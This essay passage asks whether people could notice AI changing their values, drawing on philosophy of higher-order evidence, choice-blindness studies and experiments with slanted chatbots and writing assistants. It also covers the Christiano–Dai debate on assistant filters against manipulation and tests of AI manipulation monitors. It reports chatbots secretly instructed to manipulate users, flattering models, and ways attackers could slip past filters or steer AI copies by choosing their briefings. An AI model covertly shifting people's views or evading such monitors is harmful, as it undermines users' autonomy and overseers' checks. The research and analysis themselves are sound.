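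## Whether people notice that AI has changed their values

Premise 5 is that people whose judgment AI had compromised could not detect the damage. This matters because recovery usually begins when someone suspects that something has gone wrong. Most people would start by asking themselves whether their opinions still seem right and whether they remember being talked into any of them. Philosophers have explained why this check is weak, and experiments show how often it fails.

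### The pilot short of oxygen

Higher-order evidence is evidence about how well someone is reasoning, rather than about the subject of their reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a standard case, versions of which David Christensen, Adam Elga and others have discussed. Aisha is flying an unpressurized plane and wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She reads her gauges and correctly calculates that she does. Then she checks her altitude and realizes that she is at serious risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while leaving them feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do such calculations at this altitude get the right answer only half the time.

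If Aisha did the calculation again, hypoxia could spoil the second attempt as easily as the first, and she would feel equally clear-headed both times. She also can't conclude that she is immune because she reached the answer her gauges support, since she knows what they support only through the reasoning she has cause to doubt. Christensen was an early defender of what philosophers often call Independence, the idea that she should set that reasoning aside. She would then have to go by her altitude and the record of other pilots, which give her an even chance of being right.

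Checking more of her conclusions in the same way would not help. The philosopher Sophie Horowitz points out that if Aisha could keep trusting her own answers, she could do many such calculations, count every one as correct, and infer from her perfect record that altitude never affects her. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day could make the same mistake by going through their moral opinions one by one, finding that each seems right, and concluding that the chatbot has done them no harm.

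Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues that Aisha should not doubt her conclusion, because the gauges support it just as strongly after she learns her altitude, which has nothing to do with how much fuel is in the tank. A rule to believe what her evidence supports would then conflict with a rule to suspend judgment, and she could doubt any further rule for choosing between them in the same way. On Lasonen-Aarnio's view, Aisha should stay confident about the fuel while also believing that her reasoning may well be faulty. Someone could likewise keep a moral conviction while suspecting that AI had corrupted it. But this would not help them find out whether it had, so the difficulty behind premise 5 remains whether or not Lasonen-Aarnio is right.

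Self-doubt can also move people away from the truth. Aisha was right about the fuel, so she would lose a correct belief by suspending judgment. Similarly, someone whose values had improved through honest argument with an AI would have to doubt the improvement. Aisha at least knows how often pilots go wrong at her altitude, whereas nobody knows how often people go wrong after a year of talking to a chatbot.

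### What feeling sound is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much reassurance people should take from feeling that their judgment is sound. If C means that someone's judgment is compromised and S means that it feels sound to them, then

P(C given S) = P(S given C) × P(C) / [P(S given C) × P(C) + P(S given not C) × P(not C)]

Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI has compromised someone's judgment. If compromised people are just as likely as everyone else to feel that their judgment is sound, that feeling is no evidence, and the probability stays at 30%. If instead 80% of compromised people feel this way, compared with 95% of the rest, the feeling lowers the probability to 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.905, or about 27%.

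| Compromised people who feel sound | Other people who feel sound | Chance of compromise, given feeling sound |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 30% |
| 80% | 95% | 27% |
| 12% | 95% | 5% |

Feeling that nothing is wrong would lower the probability that a person is compromised to 5% only if nearly nine out of ten compromised people felt that something was wrong. Feeling that something is wrong can be much more informative. With the numbers in the second row, it would raise the probability from 30% to about 63%, because only 5% of uncompromised people would feel that way. It would be weaker evidence in a society where everyone worried about manipulation, since many people with sound judgment would feel uneasy too.

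These percentages are only illustrations. To replace them with real ones, researchers would need to know how often people notice a change that has happened and how often they report one that hasn't. Most experiments have measured only the first.

### Opinions reversed on paper

People can fail to notice even when someone swaps their stated opinion for its opposite. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, and the others rated issues then in the news, such as whether the government should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. A paper slip covered part of the first page. When participants turned that page over, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and uncovered statements with the opposite meaning. The researchers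 then asked participants to read three of their answers aloud and explain them. Two of the three now expressed the reverse of what the person had said a few minutes earlier.

Participants caught 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, even counting those who said only afterward that something had felt wrong. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued for the opposite of their original opinion so clearly that three independent raters, who did not know the original rating, all agreed on which side they were taking. Even when people had given the most extreme ratings, 1 or 9, they missed nearly a third of the reversals. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general caught no more of the reversals than anyone else.

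Nobody gave the participants a reason to change their minds, so this was not persuasion. They trusted a false record, and anyone can misread a form. Perhaps they held these opinions too loosely for the opinions to count as values, as Lukas Gloor's idea of under-defined values would suggest. Hall and colleagues are reluctant to accept this, because it would mean about half of Swedes had no real opinion on the most prominent moral issues of the day. They also suggest the reversed opinions might have lasted if they had not told participants about the trick, but they did not test this.

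Later work in Argentina suggests that people may register such a change without knowing it. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found that people were less confident about reversed answers even when they did not notice the reversal. Unlike in Sweden, the reversals did not change how participants intended to vote. The drop in confidence is a real signal, but people feel less sure for many reasons, and these participants did not recognize its cause.

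### Advice people thought had made no difference

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, tested whether people could tell how much ChatGPT had influenced them. In December 2022, soon after the chatbot's release, they asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it. The researchers showed each of 1,851 Americans one of these answers with the switch or footbridge version of the trolley problem, and said that it came from either ChatGPT or a moral adviser. They analyzed only the 767 people who could correctly say afterward who had advised them and what the advice was.

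The advice influenced verdicts in both versions, and in the footbridge case it changed which side most people took. Yet 80% said they would have given the same verdict without it. Many of them were probably right, because they would have agreed with the advice anyway. The verdicts people said they would have given without the advice are better evidence. The researchers had assigned the advice at random, so if people could discount its influence, these imagined verdicts should have been about the same whichever advice they had read. But they differed depending on the advice, and when it came from ChatGPT, the difference was not significantly smaller than in the actual verdicts. This is a better test of awareness than the one Teng and colleagues used, which compared how likable and convincing people found two chatbots.

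While 80% of participants said they would have given the same verdict without advice, only 67% thought the others would have.

The chatbot in this experiment is now four years old, and the experiment measured only verdicts on a single case. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports follow-up studies with 1,925 people, in which ChatGPT's advice influenced some decisions but not others. People who were more afraid of being wrong were easier to influence, but how much people trusted AI was unrelated to how easily they were influenced. So being wary of AI may not protect people from its influence.

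### Help with writing

A writing assistant can influence people without appearing to give advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others used an assistant whose suggestions the researchers had slanted toward one side. In a survey afterward, 45% of those whose assistant favored social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

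The researchers also asked people about the assistant.

| | Assistant shared the writer's view | Assistant opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced | 10% | 30% |
| Thought it had affected their argument | 34% | About 20% |

People were better at spotting the slant when the assistant disagreed with them, but less likely to think it had affected what they wrote. They may have been partly right, since they also accepted fewer of its suggestions. The table's figures are not enough to apply Bayes' rule, because the researchers did not test how often people would wrongly call a balanced assistant slanted.

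Two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured people's attitudes more carefully. The first, on standardized testing, had 1,485 participants, according to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). On a five-point scale, those who wrote with a slanted assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions shifted. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

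In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks in advance, on topics such as the death penalty and fracking. People who used the assistant moved from their earlier opinions toward its position, while the control group did not move. Most users said the assistant was reasonable and balanced, and denied that it had influenced them.

### Whether warnings help

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants, before they started writing, that the assistant was biased. To the researchers' surprise, the warning did not reduce the shift. Warnings have worked much better against chatbots that argue openly. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed political topics with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. Some first read a short notice saying that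 developers or others can instruct AI to persuade people and that it may present information selectively. The notice cut the change in people's opinions by 48%. It may have prevented a larger share of the actual persuasion. The chatbot usually argued against people's first answers, so part of the change in both groups was probably regression to the mean, which no warning would prevent.

The difference may come from how the two kinds of AI influence people. Readers who have been warned can discount a chatbot's claims as they read them, but an autocomplete tool acts while people are writing their own thoughts, and they may later infer what they believe from what they wrote. However, Williams-Ceci and colleagues did not establish how the influence works, and the two studies also used different topics and AI models.

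Even a warning that works may not help people detect bad influence. Orchinik and Rand told some participants which side the chatbot would argue for, which should have helped them spot slanted claims, but this worked no better than the general notice. People may just have become more guarded. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to persuade 2,144 Americans of views that most orthodox economists share. It was less persuasive when the researchers warned people that its training data favored the opposing political party. A warning can therefore make people resist honest arguments too. Someone who resisted every argument from an AI would be safer from corruption but would miss chances to learn that they were wrong.

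People can notice an influence and still not resist it. In *How does explicit reliability guide choices?*, people followed cues that the researchers had labeled as only 50% reliable. When asked, they said the cues had influenced them, and they correctly reported more influence when more of the cues agreed with their choice. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found something similar among 2,939 people who wrote about politics with and without AI. AI made the writers seem more opinionated to readers, among other distortions. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about them.

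These results are evidence against the strongest form of premise 5, which is that people never notice what AI is doing to them. They also show that noticing is less valuable than it first seems, because people often notice an influence and still go along with it.

### Value judgments in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harm in ordinary AI use, rather than in experiments where researchers set AI up to influence people. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. One harm they looked for was distorted value judgment, in which a person makes moral judgments that do not reflect their own values.

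It is rarely clear from a transcript what someone's own values are, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for distortion, meaning how far a user handed moral judgments over to the AI. Asking the AI whether you are a good person counted as moderate, and telling it that you trust only its ethical guidance counted as severe. Typically, a user asked for a verdict on their own behavior or on someone they knew, Claude gave a confident one, and the user accepted it. For example, Claude might call a partner "toxic" and say the user should leave.

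The researchers then looked for evidence that the distortion had taken effect.

| What was distorted | Severe potential | Signs that it took effect | What the signs were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about the world | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% | Adopting a false belief or acting on it |
| Value judgments | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found | Mainly regret or similar recognition of harm |
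| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% | Mainly regret over something the user had done |

Severe cases were rare, but at these rates a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have at least 10,000 severe cases involving value judgments daily. Not everyone in these conversations would be harmed, because asking for moral advice is often sensible and the advice may fit the person's values.

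Sharma and colleagues found no cases of a distorted value judgment taking effect, but this is weak evidence that none occurred. They acknowledge that their method could detect one only if the user recognized the harm and said so in the same conversation. It would miss people who regretted the judgment a week later and people who never noticed that their values had changed, however many there were.

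The method relied less on regret to identify false beliefs. If someone adopts a conspiracy theory and ends a relationship because of it, a reader who knows the facts can recognize the error even if the person cannot. Most of the people the researchers counted in this category still held the false belief. Transcripts seldom give readers a comparable way to recognize harm to someone's values. The method was therefore worst at finding unnoticed harm to values, which is the kind that matters to premise 5.

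User ratings have a similar weakness. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion were rated positively more often than average. The researchers report that users rated conversations worse than average when a value distortion had taken effect, so the sample evidently contained some. But conversations were often put in that category because the user expressed regret, so the low ratings mostly show that people dislike conversations they regret. When people don't notice an AI's influence, they can take it for good service. In experiments on flattering AI by Cheng and colleagues, participants often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair," according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site.

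### Discovering the change later

Most of this evidence concerns what people notice during a conversation or soon afterward. The argument for early commitment depends on the stronger claim that they could not discover the change later either. Someone can miss an influence for years and then recognize it, as people sometimes do after leaving a controlling relationship. Sharma and colleagues describe some Claude users who recognized it much sooner. After sending a message that the AI had drafted, these users regretted it and wrote that "it wasn't me."

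A change in values is harder to discover later because people misremember their earlier views. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, asked students whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children. In their first experiment, 128 students returned 7 to 11 weeks later, read a one-sided text on the subject, gave their current opinion, and tried to recall their original one. Students were more likely to change their minds when the text opposed their original opinion, and their recollections were biased toward their current opinions. In 1973, George Goethals and Richard Reckman found the same bias in high school students' attitudes to busing for racial integration. After a discussion in which someone working for the researchers argued against their position, students remembered their old attitudes as closer to their new ones than they had been.

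The social writing experiment provides slight evidence that AI can have this effect. After writing about social media, participants said what they had thought of it beforehand. Their answers differed by about 14% of a standard deviation depending on which assistant they had used. The researchers had assigned the assistants at random, so the groups' real earlier opinions should have been about the same. Some participants had apparently revised their memory of their earlier opinions.

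In 1989, the psychologist Michael Ross proposed that people reconstruct an old attitude by starting from their current one and asking whether they are likely to have changed. If they assume they have been consistent, they remember their old attitude as matching their current one, even if it didn't. On this theory, people who expect AI to change them might make the opposite mistake and remember a change that never happened.

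This research doesn't rule out that people can notice a change in their deepest values. Wolfe and Williams chose spanking as their topic partly because most of their students had no children and were unlikely to have firm opinions about it. Someone who starts eating meat after 20 years as a vegetarian will know that something has changed, because their friends, habits and kitchen are full of reminders. A slow shift in how much they care about strangers would be easier to miss, because it may not change anything so visible.

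Even people who know that their values have changed may not see the change as damage. In middle age, the Russian nobleman knows that he was once a socialist, and he has a signed document to prove it. But he thinks he was wrong then, and he has to judge the change by the values he has now. Aisha would discover her mistake if she ran out of fuel over the Pacific, but there may be no comparable event to reveal that someone's values have become worse.

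Learning about the influence may not undo it either. Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the assistant's bias after they had finished writing, but their attitudes remained just as far from where they had started. The researchers could measure the shift because they had recorded the participants' opinions weeks before, while the participants had only their memories to compare with.

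## Whether outside checks could reveal the change

Outsiders might notice a change in values that people have missed in themselves, as the researchers did in the writing experiments. An AI assistant could check incoming messages for manipulation, friends could say that someone has changed, and old surveys could show what people used to think. If one of these checks worked well, premise 5 would be false even though self-examination is weak.

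### What an assistant could work out

Dai asked how the AI filters Christiano hoped for would handle a patient attacker. The attacker would tell an AI to talk to Christiano in the attacker's name, for years if necessary, until Christiano adopted some moral theory and started spreading it to his friends. Christiano replied with a simple model.

- X is the judgment a person would reach by ideal deliberation.
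- X′ is the judgment they actually reach, living among other people and their messages.
- X″ is the assistant's best estimate of X after it has seen X′.
- M is a message that an attacker sends to distort X′, hoping to distort X″ as well.

The assistant acts on X″, so an attacker who wants to control its actions has to shift X″. Christiano argued that the attacker cannot shift X″ in a predictable direction if the assistant knows everything the attacker knows.

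This follows from a general fact about probability, which is that a good estimate already allows for any change its holder can foresee. A forecaster who expects tomorrow's data to raise the estimate, on average, should raise it today. Let K be everything the assistant knows before it sees the person's judgment, including the fact that the attacker sent M. Then

average of X″, given K = average of X, given K

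The right-hand side is the assistant's estimate before it learns what the person concluded. M does not change this estimate, because X is what the person would conclude under ideal conditions, and the assistant learns nothing new about X from the attacker's decision to send M. The attacker knows nothing outside K and so has no basis for expecting X″ to be higher or lower on average.

Suppose Maria is deciding whether she should give away a tenth of her income. Her assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that ideal deliberation would lead her to say yes, and her ordinary thinking matches ideal deliberation 80% of the time. A dishonest charity then sends her a message that makes her more likely to say yes whether or not that is the right answer. After reading it, she has a 90% chance of saying yes if ideal deliberation would favor yes, and a 60% chance if it would favor no.

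| | No message | Message, and the assistant knows its effect | Message, and the assistant does not know its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Maria says yes | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Assistant's estimate if she says yes | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Assistant's estimate if she says no | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Average estimate | 50% | 50% | 65% |

An assistant that knows the effect of the message gives less weight to a yes. Maria will probably say yes, which raises its estimate by only 10 points. If she says no, as she does one time in four, the estimate falls by 30 points, so the average stays at 50%.

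The charity's message still raises Maria's chance of reaching the wrong answer from 20% to 35%, so her judgment becomes worse evidence of what she would ideally think. This means an attacker who cannot steer the assistant can still leave it less well informed. The assistant would do better to block the message or attach a warning before she reads it.

The model also protects the assistant's estimate but not Maria's own judgment. She still says yes three times out of four, and an assistant that obeys her will send the money. To protect her from the charity, the assistant would have to act on its own estimate of her ideal judgment when she disagrees, which many people would see as losing control of the assistant. Christiano acknowledged that an assistant might defer to its user in a way quite different from treating the user's judgment as evidence.

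### Where the model breaks down

Christiano himself noted another complication, that nobody has a definition of ideal deliberation. The percentages in Maria's case mean something only if there is a fact about what she would ideally conclude, and the difficulties in defining idealized values suggest that there often isn't one. Without such a fact, the assistant can still predict that the message will make her more likely to say yes, but this prediction doesn't distinguish manipulation from a good argument she had never considered. Christiano also thought that people probably do ideal deliberation together. Other people's messages would then be part of the process, so the assistant could not find Maria's ideal conclusion by asking what she would think if nobody wrote to her.

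The attacker may also know more than the assistant. In the last column of the table, the assistant doesn't know how strong the message's effect is, and the charity can raise the assistant's average estimate by 15 points. Christiano was more concerned about what attackers might know about other people. If ten of Maria's friends also say yes, their answers look like independent support unless the assistant knows that the charity wrote to them too.

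A small calculation supports Christiano's reply that many manipulative messages would lean suspiciously in one direction. Suppose honest messages move Maria's opinion at random, up as often as down, typically by about one point. If an attacker drafts five such messages each time and sends the one that moves her furthest in the desired direction, each message she receives moves her about 1.16 points that way on average. After 25 messages she has moved about 29 points, whereas 25 honest messages would usually leave her within 10 points of where she began. The assistant should notice the difference well before the 25th message.

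However, this assumes the assistant knows that honest messages would cancel out. If one side of a question has much better arguments, an honest friend will also keep moving Maria in one direction. To tell the friend from the attacker, the assistant would need to see the attacker's discarded drafts. Christiano thought this problem arose only when the right conclusion depended on something other people knew and the assistant didn't, or when the assistant had another reason to defer to a process involving other people. On a factual question, a capable assistant could often look up the answer. Ethics is harder, because many people want their moral views to develop partly through conversation with others.

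Dai's deepest objection applies even if both sides know the same things. A conversation about ethics might lead someone to a false conclusion through a philosophical error that neither they nor their assistant can recognize. The attacker's AI doesn't need to recognize the error either, since it only has to find out which arguments convince people. Equal knowledge then doesn't help the assistant, because nobody knows the fact that would expose the attack.

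Christiano also described defenses that don't require spotting every attack in advance. People who wanted his attention would usually have to put down a deposit or accept legal liability for harm, so attackers caught late, or only occasionally, would still be penalized. This would discourage fraud, but no one can collect until someone recognizes the harm. He compared the problem to cybersecurity, and thought it did not look especially hard in principle but might still be too hard for civilization to cope with.

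### What AI monitors have caught

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested something close to the assistant in Christiano's model. They had 488 Americans ask an AI for advice on everyday topics such as managing money. The AI had secret instructions to steer people toward harmful conclusions, for example that they should take big financial risks. About half used an interface that interrupted after the third reply to warn them of possible manipulation, and then labeled each manipulative reply. They could click on a reply to see the suspicious phrase, the tactic behind it and the hidden aim it might serve. On a 100-point scale, people's beliefs moved 15.3 points toward the AI's aim without the labels and 3.3 points with them.

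The interface labeled tactics using the plan that the manipulative AI wrote before each reply, but real attackers do not share their plans. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the conversation alone, they mostly failed. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Two researchers who labeled the same 100 replies scored between 0.35 and 0.49 with each other, and an AI classifier scored between 0.01 and 0.11 with them. The experiment therefore supports Christiano's claim that an assistant with the attacker's knowledge could protect people well, but suggests that getting this knowledge is the hard part.

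Monitors can do better when manipulation is more obvious. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to try ten manipulative tactics. For example, it described one hotel as a "boutique gem" and a cheaper, better-rated one in a single plain sentence. A separate AI read only the conversation, and its verdicts matched the script on about 80% of the chatbot's messages. False alarms were more common than misses.

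For some participants, a cartoon dog barked and showed a warning whenever this monitor detected manipulation. People who could simply dismiss the warnings accepted 53.7% of the chatbot's slanted suggestions, compared with 71.7% for people who had no monitor. Others had to write a reply to each warning. They accepted 63.0%, which was not significantly different from the rate in either of the other groups. With only about 30 people per group, the experiment was too small to determine which design is better, but it does show that an imperfect monitor with no access to the attacker's plans can change what people do.

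The warnings apparently worked without making people better at recognizing manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found suspicious, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and people with the monitor did not report being significantly more aware of manipulation afterward. The monitor might therefore have to stay on to be useful.

A monitor that looks for manipulative language may also miss what changes people's minds. Akbulut and colleagues had an AI judge look for such language in conversations about public policy. It found some in 30.3% of a model's replies when they had explicitly told the model to manipulate people, and in 8.8% when they had not. Appeals to fear or guilt were correlated with less change in people's beliefs, and disparaging other groups with more. These are only correlations, but they suggest that the most obviously manipulative messages are not always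 the most effective. Dai's imagined conversation about ethics might contain no suspicious language.

### A theory of good philosophical reasoning

Dai proposes solving metaphilosophy as a remedy. An assistant with a true theory of good philosophical reasoning could check a moral argument somewhat as a computer checks a mathematical proof. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it or why, so if moral arguments were like this, the assistant would not need to know the attacker's motives or see the discarded drafts. It would still have to account for the attacker choosing which good arguments to mention.

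People mostly agree about what counts as correct reasoning in mathematics and science, and Dai hopes that philosophy could reach at least that level of agreement. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai estimates that reaching it may take at least several decades, judging by the slow progress of comparable fields such as the philosophy of mathematics. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai reports making little progress alone and finding virtually nobody else interested.

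There may be no such theory to find. One commenter suggested that people simply make up ways of doing philosophy from their assumptions and surroundings, and that no way is correct, just as no preferences are. Dai thinks this possible but very strange, since it would mean that people could not determine how good a philosophical argument is even with unlimited time and computing power. Another critic suspected that Dai was confusing uncertainty about a question that has an answer with indecision between ways of reasoning that cannot be combined. The two feel alike, but more research helps only with the uncertainty. People who are undecided in this way eventually have to choose, and an assistant could not tell them that they had chosen wrongly.

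Even a true theory would help only people who accepted it, and many might reject it because it conflicted with their beliefs. Dai argued that what to do about these people is itself a philosophical question, which the theory might help to answer. The theory might justify imposing a policy on them, or persuading them by methods that would work equally well for a false conclusion. Either would look to them exactly like the attack the theory was supposed to prevent.

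AI might make the theory unnecessary. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives reasons to expect that AI will become good at philosophy, perhaps without special effort. Philosophy doesn't need laboratory experiments, so it could advance quickly, and AI can presumably imitate whatever lets humans gain philosophical knowledge. An assistant could then catch subtle errors without a complete theory of why they are errors, as good human philosophers do now.

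But the user would have to know that the AI was good at philosophy. An interview on Forethought's podcast discusses whether people could tell if an AI were superhuman at philosophy, given how hard it is to judge work beyond one's own ability. It also covers the danger that people would reject any moral reasoning that led to a strange conclusion, and so end up with something mediocre. Trusting whichever AI is most convincing instead would be worse, since a manipulative AI is good at being convincing.

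Dai also mentioned a less ambitious remedy in the comments on Christiano's *Decoupling deliberation from competition*. If people could agree on which behavior counts as manipulation, and enforce the agreement, they might avoid the worst losses without solving metaphilosophy. For example, they could require an AI to reveal whom it works for and what it is trying to achieve. There is some reason to think this would help, since the AI's influence in Smith and colleagues' experiment fell sharply when labels revealed its hidden aim. But Dai thought almost nobody was working on such agreements either.

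### Honest changes of mind

A filter good enough to stop manipulation might also stop people from learning. Dai imagined one that predicts what an uncompromised person would say and treats anything else as a possible sign of attack. If Dai changed his mind about ethics in an unexpected way and wanted to tell Christiano, his own assistant might warn him that doing so would make Christiano's assistant more likely to block him. People would learn to keep surprising ideas to themselves, and moral progress would then depend on which ideas the filters predicted.

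False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose that attackers cause 2% of sudden changes in moral opinion, and that a filter catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. Among 1,000 people who suddenly change their minds, it would correctly flag 18 and wrongly flag 98. It would also tend to flag the people with the most to teach others, just as a filter trained on average opinion in the 1780s would have flagged Jeremy Bentham.

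Christiano answered that he would judge the likely effects of a message, not whether its sender had been compromised. Users can check an assistant's explanation of what is wrong with an argument, but not a bare claim that the speaker is compromised, so his approach works better for ordinary errors. But Christiano accepted that for shared work on hard moral questions, his proposal would look a lot like the filter Dai described. He would rather postpone such work until the most dangerous period was over, and have assistants not treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. He worried that people would instead keep arguing online and tell their assistants not to interfere.

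Bad filters might also be hard to fix. To improve them, people would have to discuss the filters' mistakes, and anyone who proposed a change might be trying to weaken them. Dai feared that if the early filters were poor, people could not cooperate on better ones, and the failure would become permanent.

Another reader of the debate worried that small groups whose members trusted each other could still think well together but could not pass on what they learned, because outsiders would not know whether they were sincere. Christiano had suggested that groups might deliberate separately for a long time and meet again later. He admitted that reuniting might be hard, since either side might have decided to manipulate the other in the meantime. They could share detailed records of what they had been doing, but he expected the process to be messy.

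Experiments so far give mixed evidence on how far warnings spread distrust. The short notice that Orchinik and Rand tested did not significantly lower people's trust in generative AI. In Smith and colleagues' study, people trusted AI less in general after learning that it had manipulated them, whether or not they had seen the labels. Those who had seen the labels lost more confidence that AI assistants have users' best interests in mind. Neither study tested Dai's fear that people would come to distrust each other.

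### Friends, old records and comparison groups

Friends may notice a change the person has missed, because they remember what the person used to be like. Dai noticed such a change in acquaintances who believed that the 2020 election was stolen. One of them, whom Dai had trusted with a large amount of money, later feared for Dai's life because Dai was about to get a COVID vaccine. Noticing the change did not help Dai reverse it, because each side thought the other had been misled. An assistant whose user had stopped trusting it would have the same difficulty. Friends are also less useful as a check if the same AI has influenced all of them, since they will have changed together.

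Dated records avoid this problem. An opinion that someone wrote down in 2020 stays the same even if their views later change, and a large survey from that year records the views of a whole population. Archives from before AI use was widespread also preserve the reasons people gave, which surveys usually leave out. If researchers asked the same questions every few years, they could detect a slow shift in values that nobody had noticed in themselves. They would need to check that the words still meant the same thing, since people's idea of "harm" or "fairness" can change while their answers stay the same.

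Records alone can't show that AI caused a shift. Researchers could compare people who use AI heavily with people who hardly use it. If agreement with some moral statement fell from 60% to 50% among heavy users and from 58% to 55% among light users, researchers might attribute the extra 7-point drop to AI. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI, but light users may differ from heavy users in age, work or religion, and their values may have been moving differently anyway. Light users also talk to people who use AI, so some of its influence reaches them indirectly, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

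Such people are also becoming hard to find. Only 0.6% of Smith and colleagues' participants, or about three people, had never used AI, while more than half used it daily or almost daily. The researchers recruited online, among people interested in asking AI for advice, so the share of people who have never used AI is certainly higher in the whole population. But that share will probably shrink, so anyone who wants to make this comparison in 2035 would benefit from starting to record people's values now.

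Even a perfect measurement of what AI had changed would not show that the change was corruption. American support for same-sex marriage more than doubled between the mid-1990s and the early 2020s, before chatbots were in common use. People who saw this as moral progress and people who saw it as decline could agree on every survey number. If AI caused an equally large change, people could still disagree in the same way, and they would have to settle the disagreement using the values they held by then. Outside checks can therefore refute the claim that nobody could discover a change in values, but not the claim that nobody could show it was damage.

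Records of how the change happened would be more useful. Saved conversations could show whether an AI had lied or hidden its purpose, and people could compare its behavior with what they had said in advance they would accept. Researchers could also randomly assign people to assistants from different companies and follow them for years. If the groups' values diverged, chance would have determined part of what people cared about, which would give both groups some reason to distrust the change. But if every assistant pushed people the same way, as the three companies' chatbots did in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the groups' values would change in the same direction and comparing them would not reveal the influence.

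## Fixing values now compared with waiting

Premise 6 is that fixing present values is better than risking corruption. Whether this is true depends partly on what people would fix. They could fix particular verdicts, such as a permanent ban on slavery, or they could fix a procedure for revising values. A milder option is to store a detailed record of present values, which later people could consult but would not have to obey.

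### A constitution that AI enforces

Verdicts are the easiest to write down, but any list leaves things out. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) imagined human values as a sum of some 245 parts and a powerful AI that is given only ten of them. The AI sacrifices the other 235 to pursue those ten, for example by restricting people's liberty to keep them safe. This objection is weaker against a short list of prohibitions, since a ban on torture leaves people free to pursue everything else. Yudkowsky also complained that people who proposed such lists never included a way out in case their principles were wrong.

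A constitution can be much longer than a list, and *AGI and Lock-in* explains how AI could make one last. MacAskill's essay for Forethought turns the idea into a series of steps for a dominant world power:

1. Build an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. Give it the means to do so, either by letting it run the country or by designing every military and police robot to obey the constitution.
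3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that nobody can easily destroy them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check that the working copies, which learn and change, still have the same goal.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain what the US Constitution means.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest further checks. An institution could brief several restored copies in different ways and have them discuss the answer, or let many AIs with slightly different backgrounds vote, so that random changes cancel out. It could also look for warning signs, such as an AI endorsing something that less-informed versions of itself strongly oppose. But moral learning would produce the same kind of disagreement. A copy of an average mind from 1800 would strongly oppose much of what its better-informed successors believed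 by 2000. An institution that treated every such disagreement as a fault would keep its original errors, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that an extreme version of this check might halt progress in philosophy.

Restored copies may also be vulnerable to manipulation. Each one has to learn about the current situation from somebody, and it remembers nothing of earlier attempts. A person who controlled the briefing could privately try thousands of versions of it and use the one that produced the ruling they wanted. Briefing several copies differently helps only if no one person controls all the briefings.

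AI companies already publish documents called constitutions, but these are much weaker than the one MacAskill imagines, which would bind everyone indefinitely. Claude's constitution, whose January 2026 revision is discussed on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), is meant to steer an AI model, and Anthropic can revise it again.

The same technology could preserve a record with no power to enforce anything. Later people could ask a stored mind from 2026 what it thought of their plans and then ignore the answer. Such a record would do little harm if present values turned out to be wrong, but it would help only people who still wanted to consult it.

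### A procedure for finding out what people would want

Yudkowsky's own proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), fixes a procedure for reaching value judgments without fixing the judgments themselves. A very advanced AI would predict what people would want if they were better informed, had longer to think, had become more like the people they hope to be, and had gone through these changes together. It would act only where these idealized wishes agreed.

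The AI would have less reason to act on a wish that was hard to predict, contradicted itself, or would make no sense to the person today. Yudkowsky wanted such problems to weaken a reason to act much more than a reason to refrain. If people's distant idealized selves valued cheesecake for reasons people today couldn't understand, the AI should not fill the world with it, but should probably stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecake.

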